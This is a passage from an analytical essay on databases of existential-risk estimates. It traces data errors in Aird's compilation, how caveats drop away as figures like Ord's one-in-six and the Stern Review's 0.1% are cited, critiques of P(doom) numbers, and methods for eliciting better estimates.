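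The absurd error did less damage than the plausible ones because it was easier to notice. The file had twelve unconditional estimates of catastrophe from AI, counting Tallinn's. With the mistakes in place, their mean was 358%, which anybody would question. Their median was 5.25%, which would not have given anyone a reason to look for a mistake, but it rises to 7.5% when the three wrong numbers are corrected.

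The Metaculus row went wrong in a less visible way. The annualised copy uses its median of 1%, while the import uses its mean of 8%. Both figures were copied correctly from the cell, but one row became two forecasts that differ by a factor of eight. The *Fixed typos* revision then changed the accompanying text to a mean of 7%, but left the stored probability at 0.08. Both copies also recorded a single snapshot of a forecast that people were still revising. A reader's July 2025 comment on *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* put the Metaculus forecast for extinction by 2100 at about 0.3%. Using that figure in the annualised copy would lower its mean by only 0.1 percentage points, to 18.1%, but would lower the geometric mean of odds from 11.1% to 9.8%.

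### What one number leaves out

Many entries in the database aren't single numbers, so correcting every typing error would still have left some estimates misrepresented. Leslie's "at or above 30%" became 0.3 and Bostrom's "probably at or above 25%" became 0.25, which turned lower limits into best guesses. Armstrong's three answers of 50%, 40% and 33% became 0.4.

The import used the midpoint of each range, which is reasonable for 33–50%, where the ends are close together. In the row from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the midpoint of 0.004% is half the upper end and 2,500 times the lower end, so the lower end has almost no effect on it. A geometric midpoint would be about 0.0001%, some 35 times lower. The upper end was already 100 times too high before it reached Metaforecast, which made the imported midpoint too high as well.

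The field for "Yes" also doesn't show whether Yes is a good or bad outcome. In most rows it means a disaster, but in Rees's row it means that civilisation survives, and in one of Ord's it means that humanity fulfils its potential. There is no field for the period an estimate covers either. Simpson's 0.2% per year is a smaller number than MacAskill's 1% for the century, so sorting the estimates by size would put Simpson among the optimists, although his rate adds up to 18% over a century.

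The developers kept Aird's notes in a description field, and anyone who opens a question can read them. Ord's row still has his warning that the figures show only "the right order of magnitude". But the notes were written for a spreadsheet. Metaforecast's users could read beside Ord's one in six that his business-as-usual estimate was on the "conditional estimates sheet", which exists only in Aird's spreadsheet. NunoSempere's second *Daily commit* (2021) removed the original estimate from descriptions where it was a whole-number percentage, such as MacAskill's 1%, since the probability field already held it. The original estimate stayed in the other rows, including those with ranges or approximations, where readers need it to see that the stored number is somebody's interpretation.

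Handling the entries in bulk damaged some details. The links for the economist Bryan Caplan's four conditional estimates of a lasting totalitarian world government end in 904, 905, 906 and 907. Only the 904 link matches the address that other rows give for Aird's conditional sheet. The others probably arose because spreadsheet programs add one to a number when a user drags a cell downwards, and if so they lead nowhere useful. The table version of the file also had no column for the estimator, so a reader would have had to follow the link to Aird's spreadsheet to learn that the 30% estimate was Leslie's.

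Metaforecast rates quality on a scale of one to five stars. According to its launch post, *Introducing Metaforecast*, the rating is based on the forecasting platform, the number of forecasts and, for prediction markets, how much money is available to trade. Volunteers who knew the platforms helped to set the ratings. Because the import treated the whole database as one platform, Tallinn's remark about "Schelling points", the 2008 survey and Ord's figures from *The Precipice* all received two stars. The developers hoped that ratings would come to reflect accuracy as results became available, but there will be no such results for extinction estimates.

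Other tools can also pick up numbers from Metaforecast. In February 2021, a few weeks before these revisions, a reader commenting on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out that another forecasting tool, Elicit, could search Metaforecast, and linked to the first 120 results for "existential risk". A user of such a tool would be at least three steps from the estimator's words, which pass through Aird's row and Metaforecast's record before reaching the search result. Correcting the record at one step fixes the later ones only if they fetch the data again, and it doesn't change figures that people have already copied out.

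## How are compilations cited as evidence, and what is lost on the way?

Hedge drift is the loss of a claim's caveats as people repeat it. When a writer fits an estimate into a sentence, the easiest words to cut are the ones that limit it, such as "informal", "if" or "perhaps". The next writer quotes the shortened version, and after a few repetitions a guess looks like a research finding, even if nobody has lied.

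The 2008 survey came with strong caveats, and some later writers kept them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cited it in 2017 and explained why its estimates were probably unreliable. A copy of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* warns that the survey's extinction figures probably reflect the participants' cognitive biases, but the warning is in the text above the table, so anyone who copies only a row leaves it out.

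Aird predicted that people would repeat Ord's one-in-six estimate much as they had repeated the survey. A recent journal article and a recent lecture by a minister give some idea of how far he was right.

### Ord's one in six in a journal and a lecture

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) treats estimates carefully in *Extinction of the human species*, a short review of what researchers know about the possible causes of human extinction. He cites the Cambridge review for its analysis of methods and takes no probabilities from it. He reports Ord's total with Ord's warning that it shows only the right order of magnitude, and adds that it would be reasonable to think some guesswork went into it. He also mentions the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

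Even so, some distinctions are lost. ÓhÉigeartaigh says at the start that he will use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, because his subject is extinction. Later he describes Ord's 1 in 10 for AI as the likelihood of extinction from unaligned AI. Ord had said in an interview that he wasn't claiming AI is an extinction risk, since people might survive under an AI's control. A reader who knows only the review would wrongly think that Ord had put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 10.

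The review then notes that Ord's total is similar to the 19% from "a 2008 survey of global catastrophic risk experts". ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that both figures are subjective, but he doesn't say that the survey was informal or that it apparently had only 13 participants. He gives no other estimate of the total, although MacAskill's 1% and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament medians of 6% (experts) and 1% (superforecasters) were available. Each sentence about the two figures is defensible, but a reader would reasonably conclude that informed estimates cluster a little below 20%.

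The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) states that conclusion outright. It is the text of a lecture that Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, gave at the University of Tasmania in May. He defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "no survivors, no recovery, no second act", and gives Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of this happening within a hundred years. He adds that surveys of experts have produced similar figures.

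Ord's estimate includes catastrophes that leave survivors, so the 1 in 6 doesn't fit Leigh's definition. Later in the lecture, Leigh allows that a disaster that permanently prevents recovery could belong in the same category, which is closer to Ord's meaning. The claim about surveys is also too strong. The 2008 survey produced a similar figure, but for extinction by 2100, the tournament's experts gave about a third of Ord's number and its superforecasters about a seventeenth.

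Leigh cites Newberry (2021), *How many lives does the future hold?*, for the surveys, but that report estimates how many people will ever live. It may mention surveys of extinction risk in passing, but a listener who wanted to know who had been surveyed, and when, would have to look for the answer in a report on a different subject. Leigh also cites the report for a claim on its actual topic, that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one.

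Despite the mistake, much of Leigh's argument would survive a far lower estimate. He cites the economist Charles Jones, who calculates how much people should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI from what they already pay to reduce other risks of death. If people will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the implied value of a life is $10 million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a policy that removed a tenth of the danger would be worth about $167,000 to each person at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, and $10,000 at an estimate of 1%.

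A policy that costs $1,000 per person passes the test either way, while one that costs $50,000 passes only with Ord's figure. Leigh warns that nobody can specify these probabilities as an insurer would, and he doesn't use the 1 in 6 to recommend a particular amount of spending. In his lecture, he uses the number mostly to persuade economists that the subject deserves their attention. Anyone citing the sentence to justify an expensive policy would be relying on it much more heavily than he does.

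### Who links to the database?

Most of the visible links to Aird's database come from the community that produced it. The Effective Altruism Forum page for *Database of existential risk estimates* lists 54 posts and comments that link to it, from the forum and its sister site LessWrong. Of these, 47 date from 2020 or 2021, five from 2022, one from November 2024 and one from July 2026. Some are Aird's own, and one is a second copy of his post. The list omits journal articles, reports and anyone who used a number without a link, but it suggests that forum users link to the database much less often than they once did.

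Several of the titles are about how to spend money, including *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (2020), *Long-Term Future Fund: May 2021 grant recommendations* and *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026). Others are more general, such as *Interactively Visualizing X-Risk* (2022). Readers can't tell from a link whether the writer relied on a number or only recommended the database as further reading. But the choice of entry can matter a great deal to a donor, as discount rates show.

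A donor who discounts future benefits for the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy them needs a yearly risk, r. A benefit t years away then counts for (1 − r)^t of its full value, and the expected length of humanity's future is about 1/r years. Ord's 1 in 6 over a century converts to 0.18% a year, and MacAskill's 1% over 80 years to 0.013%. A benefit 50 years away keeps 91% of its value at Ord's rate and 99% at MacAskill's, so the choice of estimate makes little difference. But the expected future is about 550 years at Ord's rate and about 8,000 at MacAskill's, so a donor who cares about the whole future would value it nearly 15 times more highly using MacAskill's row of the compilation instead of Ord's.

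Ord expects existential risk to fall over time, so a donor who treats his estimate as a constant yearly rate adds an assumption that Ord rejects. Anyone who reads only the resulting discount rate will find it hard to tell that the assumption came from the donor.

CSER, the Cambridge centre behind the original review, describes its expanded database as a "repository for collective judgement across the Existential Risk Studies community". On the same page, it sensibly advises researchers to "avoid the temptation to blindly repeat these estimates as facts", but its description makes that advice harder to follow. "Collective judgement" suggests a panel that met, argued and agreed. The people in the database never did this, and some gave their numbers in order to disagree with others on the list. If CSER called the database a collection of individual judgements, writers would have less room to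 cite it as the view of a field.

CSER advises particular caution in highly public settings because people can easily sensationalise the numbers, and it says that "less scrupulous communicators" can hijack even responsible coverage. That does happen, but in the best-documented case of hedge drift in this field, the drift began in the researchers' own report.

### More dangerous than a car?

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) sets out the main threats to humanity for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation. The team worked at two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute, and included Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the criticism of the 2008 survey a year later. The report appears to be one of the four sources behind the "5–19%" that a forum user had been telling people.

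Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, reconstructed what happened next in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an email to a journalist. According to the report's main text, the Stern Review had "suggested" that humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out in any given year. This was technically accurate but misleading, because the Review had only assumed the figure for its economic model. A full-page quotation elsewhere in the report repeated the sentence but then treated the suggestion as an estimate, adding that "if this estimate is correct", extinction events are over five times as dangerous to a typical person as car crashes.

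On 29 April 2016 The Atlantic published *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*, Robinson Meyer's article about the report. Its subtitle quoted the report's comparison word for word but left out the "if" clause before it, which changed the meaning. This is hedge drift in its simplest form. The article also said that the Stern Review had "estimated" the risk, and that the Global Challenges Foundation estimated a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. The 9.5% is only the 0.1% a year compounded over a hundred years, so the article made it seem that both had produced estimates when neither had.

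Other outlets soon repeated the claim. The news site Newser covered it the same day in *We should be more afraid of asteroids, pandemics, and Terminators* (Harthorne, 2016), and Fortune magazine covered it on 4 May in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016). A user of the technology site Slashdot, posting as HughPickens.com, summarised Meyer's article in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* and The Irish Times' *Apocalypse soon?* also drew on the report, and in July IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, used the comparison. The table shows whom each credited with the 0.1%.

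| Where the figure appears | Who is credited | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, main text | Stern Review | "suggested" |
| The same report, full-page quotation | Stern Review | "suggested", then "this estimate" |
| *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* | Stern Review | "estimated" |
| Geier | Stern Review | "believe there is" |
| HughPickens.com | Global Challenges Foundation | "estimates" |
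| BioEdge | "Scientists" | "have suggested" |
| The Irish Times | Nobody | "It is estimated" |
| IEET | Stern Review | "stipulated" |

The Irish Times gave readers no name to look up for the figure. The Slashdot summary also changed what the estimate was about. Meyer had written that the risk from climate change or an accidental nuclear war was much higher than some other risk, and had given Stern's figure in the next sentence. HughPickens.com combined the two sentences, so an assumption about extinction from any cause became the Foundation's estimate for two particular causes. IEET, the last of these outlets to publish, used the most accurate verb but still compared Stern's assumed figure with the real death rate on American roads.

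In the United States, about 1 person in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year, or 0.0106%. Stern's 0.1% is 9.4 times that, so "more than five times" was cautious. (Geier converted the lifetime risk of a fatal crash, 1 in 120, to 1.2%, but it is 0.83%.) The report referred to a "typical person", but the crash figure, the half of the comparison based on data, was for Americans, as Newser's version specified.

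Newser introduced a more serious confusion by repeating the report's loose definition of an "extinction event" as one that kills at least 10% of humanity. Stern's figure was for the end of the whole species, and the comparison with cars only works if everybody dies. If an event with a 0.1% yearly chance kills a tenth of the population, any one person's chance of dying in it is 0.01% a year, slightly less than the risk from cars. Sandman thought the loose definition made the report's claim more cautious, because a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity must be at least as likely as one that kills everyone. This is correct, but the additional disasters add little to a person's risk of dying unless they are common or very deadly.

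Sandman says that only two events, both pandemics, have ever killed 10% of the world's population. If both happened within the past 2,000 years, the rate is 1 in 1,000 a year, which happens to match Stern's number. That record would have supported only a much weaker claim, that such disasters have historically been about as dangerous to an individual as cars are now, or a few times more dangerous if they killed a third of humanity instead of a tenth. Modern medicine also makes the old rate a doubtful guide.

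A critic on Tumblr was the first to attack the Stern figure, pointing out that it was a modelling assumption. The Global Priorities Project accepted the main point in an errata post that linked to the criticism, and persuaded The Atlantic to change the article and add a note. In the note, the assumption appeared as "the .01 chance of human extinction per year", which is ten times the Stern figure of 0.1%, or 0.001. Separately, the statistician Salil Mehta attacked the calculations in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article* (2016), accusing the report of "egregious probability blunders".

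Sandman thought the researchers had done as much as anyone could reasonably expect. But while The Atlantic corrected its page, the error remained in copies. A blog that reposted Meyer's article in May 2016 kept the original wording, and IEET repeated the comparison about two months after the correction. The copy of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* that warns readers about the 2008 survey presents the car-crash claim as an estimate by the Global Challenges Foundation, just below the survey table, and does not mention the errata.

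Sandman also argued that the mistake doesn't much affect the report's point, which was that people take precautions against unlikely dangers like car crashes and should do the same for global catastrophes. That argument holds without a number, but the claim that made the news, that extinction is a greater danger to an individual than a car crash, does not.

The comparison could still be true. The 2022 tournament is a fairer test because its participants were actually estimating extinction. The superforecasters' 1% by 2100 comes to about 0.013% a year, or 1.2 times an American's annual risk of dying in a car crash. The experts' 6% comes to 0.079% a year, or 7.5 times the car risk. The 2008 survey's 19% would make the risk of extinction over 21 times as high as the car risk. The headline was misleading because the answer depends almost entirely on whose estimate is used.

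Assumptions are often reported as predictions in this way. Sandman's other example is from 2004, when Martin Meltzer, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, ran a set of assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic through a program called FluAid and got a hypothetical 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Many news reports described this as the number of deaths that the agency had "predicted" from bird flu. In both cases the original authors had stated the condition, but the number was easier to remember, so people repeated only the number.

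### P(doom)

Some figures lack caveats even before anyone cites them. People who discuss the dangers of AI often ask each other for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to a disaster caused by AI, and lists of well-known people's answers circulate online. The term doesn't specify what counts as doom or by when, so one person may mean extinction this century and another any permanent loss of human control, at any time.

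The same problem can affect a precisely worded forecast when people quote only its title. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity before 2040", based on predictions from more than 1,300 forecasters. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Someone who saw only the title and the percentage would think the forecasters were nearly certain of something much bigger.

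This example comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the best-known critique of these numbers, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, but they worry that governments may restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, based on probabilities that nobody can justify. They argue that a government owes people an explanation for such restrictions, and that a bare percentage doesn't provide one.

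They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, but there are none for extinction caused by AI, and they think the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution can't tell us whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves subjective judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

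Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is the 2022 tournament, which they regard as the most careful exercise of its kind. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The forecasters explained their reasoning in detail, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that they mostly speculated about the same scenarios as everyone else.

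Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who can't explain their estimates of rare events can't justify them with a good record either, because a record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting such events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. F always reports it, while G never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one in a million chance. F is better, but their forecasts differ only on rare events, and only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the Brier score, F would need about a trillion.

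These totals assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck affects each score separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. If all the questions concerned events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Collecting that many would be hard, and skill at forecasting rare events such as shipping accidents might not carry over to AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a habit of overestimating such risks "empirically undetectable".

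They also think the errors are likely to be mostly overestimates. Besides the selection effects that Aird had noticed, they point to the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset, whereas giving 1% to something that never happens brings almost no penalty. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to estimate high. They add that the score rewards people for reporting the mean of their uncertainty. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report about 5%, which is far above the lower possibility and doesn't show how uncertain they are.

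This part of the critique applies less well to the estimates in the compilations, because hardly any of the estimators expected anyone to score them. Ord and Rees risked no penalty by giving low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise anyone who uses the numbers at all to give more weight to the superforecasters than to the AI experts, because trained forecasters have done better than specialists in the past. The tournament's first results, published a year later, don't support this, as the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

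Narayanan and Kapoor's most useful example for studying hedge drift is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Ord puts the risk from AI lower, at 10%, and considers it the greatest danger humanity faces. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

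But they need numbers to make the point. They write that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimism, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. That figure shows how much they disagree with Khan far better than the word "optimist" could. Words like "negligible" are estimates too, and their meaning changes even more easily in citation, because nobody can check whether a later writer means the same size of risk.

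Some replies missed the argument. The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, but they had already said they largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They objected that these particular probabilities have too little evidence behind them to justify costly laws.

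A reader's comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a better objection. The essay claims both that nobody knows the risk and that restricting AI would be unnecessary or harmful, but if the first is true, nobody can be confident of the second. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that work across a range of possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asks why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. The objection seems right, and it shows that their advice needs something like a compilation. A government that wants a policy to work across the range has to know the range, and it can't learn that from a single quoted P(doom).

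## Are compilations better than nothing, and how could they be improved?

Whether a compilation is better than nothing depends on what people would use without one. In *Why we need a database of existential risk estimates*, a five-minute conference talk in 2020, Aird imagined someone with $1 billion who wants to prevent an existential catastrophe and must choose between nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Refusing to form a view on which is more likely won't help, because the person still has to choose. Ignoring the experts won't help much either, because the person's own opinion has most of the same weaknesses as expert opinion.

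The person could also use words instead of numbers. Aird thought this was a reasonable option but not the best, because people can agree on a phrase like "remote possibility" when one of them means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. Estimates of nuclear extinction show how large the differences hidden by such words can be. A Forecasting Research Institute post compares the nuclear results of its 2022 Persuasion Tournament with earlier estimates.

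| Source | What it estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aird, 2021 | Contribution of nuclear risk to total existential risk by 2100, an extrapolated median | 1.58% |
| 2008 survey | Extinction through nuclear wars before 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament's nuclear experts | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe through nuclear war by 2120 | 0.1% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% |
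| Pamlin and Armstrong | Unrecoverable collapse or extinction by 2115 | 0.005% |

All six estimates would count as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but the highest is 316 times the lowest. A government deciding whether to store food for a nuclear winter might reasonably act on the highest and ignore the lowest.

A compilation also helps people find sources. A commenter on *Database of existential risk estimates* was writing a report on existential risks for the Foresight Centre, a think tank at the Estonian parliament, and had found a couple of useful sources there that were new to them. This is one person's experience, but a compilation can help in this way even if its estimates are wrong.

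### The case against

The main worry is that a list makes weak numbers look credible. The Forecasting Research Institute's post reports that the tournament's results were within the range of earlier forecasts, but that is weak support for them, because almost any careful estimate would fall in a range that wide.

Aird listed other possible harms in his slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*. A collection of probabilities may give too much weight to one type of evidence. It may also damage its maker's reputation. He expected some people to call it arrogant to quantify the unknowable, others to object to "dangerously implying nuclear war is unlikely", and others to dislike seeing guesses by "random bloggers and cranks" taken seriously.

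He also conceded, in a comment on his post, that the database draws more attention to the numbers than to the wording and context around them, and said he would probably discuss hedge drift if he wrote the post again. Even well-informed readers can lose track of the wording. In the comments on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, one critic calls Ord's nuclear estimates too high and describes them as estimates of extinction, although Ord was estimating existential catastrophe.

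That critic's view would also be hard to put in a spreadsheet, because a row that recorded only a low probability of extinction would make the critic look unworried about nuclear war. The critic agrees that people shouldn't focus on nuclear war as a direct cause of extinction, and would judge most ways of protecting poor neutral countries from nuclear winter by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But the critic also thinks that a war that wrecked the nuclear powers could disrupt international cooperation, undo some of the good features of liberal democracy, or lead to the release of biological weapons.

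Compilations could also crowd out better research if people look up a number instead of studying the question. There is little sign of this in the field so far. Karger and Tetlock planned their tournament, a more careful effort, partly because people kept citing Ord's table of guesses.

Aird's slides raise the further doubt that people's decisions often don't depend on the size of a risk. Sometimes they clearly do. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* summarises a survey in which nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear event killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and superforecasters put it at about 1%. If nuclear-armed states regularly reviewed their systems for ways an accidental launch could happen, the experts expected the risk to fall by 20% and the superforecasters by 10%. The reviews would therefore remove one percentage point of risk by the experts' estimates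 and a tenth of a point by the superforecasters'. Of that tenfold difference, a factor of five comes from the groups' estimates of the risk and a factor of two from their estimates of how well the reviews would work.

### Do many anchors cancel out?

Aird hoped that a variety of estimates would "throw anchors in many directions". The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested anchoring by spinning a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The gap between the median answers was about 36% of the gap between the two irrelevant numbers.

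If a number that people believe to be random can anchor their judgement, an expert's estimate probably can too. Suppose a reader would have put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1% without seeing any estimates, and moves 36% of the way towards the average of the estimates shown. Ord's 17% and the 2008 survey's 19% average 18%, which would move the reader to about 7%. The eight entries in the annualised copy of Aird's spreadsheet average 18.2%, which would give about the same result. The six extra estimates, meant to dilute the influence of the first two, would make almost no difference because their average is about the same.

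The real effect may be smaller or larger for tiny probabilities, and readers may respond to the spread as well as the average. Someone who sees MacAskill's 1% in the list may feel more comfortable keeping their own 1%. So the database probably does more to show that experts disagree than to cancel out readers' anchors.

The units may also anchor people's judgments, since the public gives far lower estimates in odds than in percentages. A column of odds beside the percentages in Aird's database would therefore help.

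### How accurate are forecasts this far ahead?

Aird believed that the numbers were probably better than nothing, "plausibly by a very large margin". He also thought that experts' estimates of distant, extreme events would probably be closer to the truth than most readers' own, but he said he wasn't sure and knew of no directly relevant evidence. The indirect evidence he knew of was discouraging, because Tetlock's research had found that expert forecasts are often unreliable even a few years ahead. The tournament's early results are also discouraging, since individual forecasters did no better than simple rules.

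For unprecedented events, even the simple rules are hard to apply. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most forecasters who looked for a base rate of nuclear catastrophe, defined as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, answered zero. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years (1.3% or 2.6% a year), depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event.

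Some of those who started from zero used the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in n years, the rule gives 95% confidence that its yearly probability is below 3/n. With 77 years of records, the limit is 3.9% a year, which would make the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about 95%. The record alone therefore rules out almost nothing, and the superforecasters' 4% and the experts' 8% come mostly from judgement about politics, escalation and nuclear winter.

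We don't yet know whether the extinction estimates in these compilations are more accurate than a thoughtful reader's guess, so the main reason to compile them is that readers can learn from the sources and from how the estimates disagree.

### What Aird changed for nuclear risk

Aird's slides set out the design of his later nuclear database, which was the on-screen example in his talk. A curator would keep one collection up to date, accept suggestions from readers and sort the estimates into categories, as Aird had already done. The main new step is to extrapolate from estimates of slightly different things to a few key quantities, such as the yearly probability of any nuclear conflict. The curator would publish the assumptions behind each extrapolation and might weight the estimates. Aird was unsure about parts of this plan and asked his audience whether his extrapolations were sensible.

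Aird had good reasons to choose the quantities carefully. In *9 mistakes to avoid when thinking about nuclear risk*, an unfinished draft from 2021, he calls "How likely is nuclear war, and how bad would it be?" a bad question. A nuclear war could involve one detonation or tens of thousands, and the expected deaths could be in the thousands or the billions. Attacks on cities also kill more people at once and send far more soot into the atmosphere than attacks on missile silos. Aird thought nuclear winter was likely if thousands of weapons hit densely populated places and unlikely if fewer than a hundred did, and he wished he knew more about the cases in between.

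Finer categories leave fewer estimates in each. The May 2020 copy of the general database has only nine nuclear entries, so dividing them into four sizes of war and two kinds of target would leave about one per category. A curator can fill the categories by extrapolating, but the added estimates then depend partly on the curator's own assumptions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's list is an example of the difficulty. Its 1.58% estimate, which probably comes from the nuclear database, is higher than the other five estimates listed with it.

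The 1.58% "contribution" to total existential risk is also ambiguous. It could mean 1.58 percentage points or 1.58% of the total, which would be about 0.26 points if the total is Ord's one in six. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the figure among probabilities, which suggests it means percentage points.

The older entries would lead us to expect a high median. If we convert the eight nuclear war entries in the May 2020 copy to estimates per century, assuming a constant yearly rate, their median is about 1%, ten times Ord's estimate. Three of the four highest, from Denkenberger, Sandberg and McIntyre, are estimates of lost future potential, not probabilities.

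Aird also wondered whether he should multiply distributions instead of single numbers. Ord's estimates of 5% for a full-scale war and 2% for such a war being final multiply to 0.1%. Suppose someone thinks the chance of war is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, and the chance that it would be final is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%. The averages are still 5% and 2%. If the two uncertainties are independent, the average product is still 0.1%, but the possible products range from 0.002% to 0.31%, which the single number doesn't show. If the conditions that make war more likely also make it deadlier, so that the two low values occur together and the two high values occur together, the average rises to 0.16%. Multiplying distributions is therefore worth the effort mainly when the steps are related.

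The slides also propose a paper to accompany the database, which may matter as much as the calculations. In an *Appendix* of research ideas that he was still updating in 2022, Aird describes the many nuclear forecasting questions he wrote for Metaculus. He had always meant to summarise the results but ran out of time. He expected many decision-makers to lack the time, interest or background to work through such a list themselves. The same document describes the 80,000 Hours nuclear profile, the source of McIntyre's entry, as a fairly quick investigation with some issues. Readers of the database would benefit from seeing that remark beside the number.

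### How structured elicitation works

A curator can only record what estimators provide, so improving a compilation's entries requires asking for estimates in better ways. Structured expert elicitation begins with a question precise enough that all the experts interpret it the same way. The organisers then train the experts with practice questions. An expert who finds that only half of their 90% confidence ranges contain the right answer learns to widen them.

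The experts then go through rounds of answers and anonymous feedback, as in the Delphi technique. Much of the benefit comes from finding misunderstandings. If one expert says 10% for "nuclear conflict" and another says 1%, the feedback may show that the first counted even a single detonation while the second imagined hundreds. They may agree once they answer the same question.

Finally, the organisers may weight experts' answers by their accuracy on checkable test questions, as in Cooke's method. For each test question, experts give a low value they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value they think has a 5% chance of being too low. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. An expert with five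 true answers below the range and five above it is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

The weights can change the result a lot. If three experts put a risk at 2%, 5% and 20%, their plain average is 9%. If their scores give them weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the weighted average is 2.9%.

This works best when the test questions resemble the question of interest. Such test questions are hard to find for extinction, for reasons the tournament's nuclear forecasts illustrate.

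| Nuclear question | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The groups differ most on the question that nobody will be able to score and barely differ on the one that will soon be resolved, although only four nuclear experts answered the latter. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict. Skill at predicting conflicts is weak evidence of understanding nuclear winter.

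Waiting won't settle which group is right either. Experts gave humanity a 99.45% chance of surviving nuclear weapons until 2100, and superforecasters gave it 99.926%. If humanity does survive, someone who had thought both groups equally likely to be right should favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.005 to 1. Organisers can weight forecasts by accuracy for the early steps in a chain, such as whether anyone uses a nuclear weapon, but they have no comparable test for the last step.

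### One entry in a better format

The Forecasting Research Institute's table lists the superforecasters' estimate as "Nuclear extinction risk by 2100" and gives the number. The entry could include more detail.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | Median of 0.074% |
| Exact outcome | Extinction, or a population below 5,000, because of incidents involving nuclear weapons. Includes terrorism; excludes dirty bombs, weapons tests, accidental detonations and power plant accidents |
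| Horizon | October 2022 to the end of 2100, about 78 years |
| Same group, other dates | 0.001% by the end of 2030 and 0.01% by the end of 2050 |
| Conditions | None. The question doesn't fix the size of arsenals or the effort people put into prevention |
| Estimators | 88 superforecasters |
| Method | Individual judgements, which forecasters could revise over four stages of discussion |
| Earlier estimates seen | Those of teammates and other teams. Published estimates: unknown |
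| Verbatim wording | The full question, whose core is "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" |
| Date | Final forecasts by 31 October 2022 |
| Curator's changes | None |

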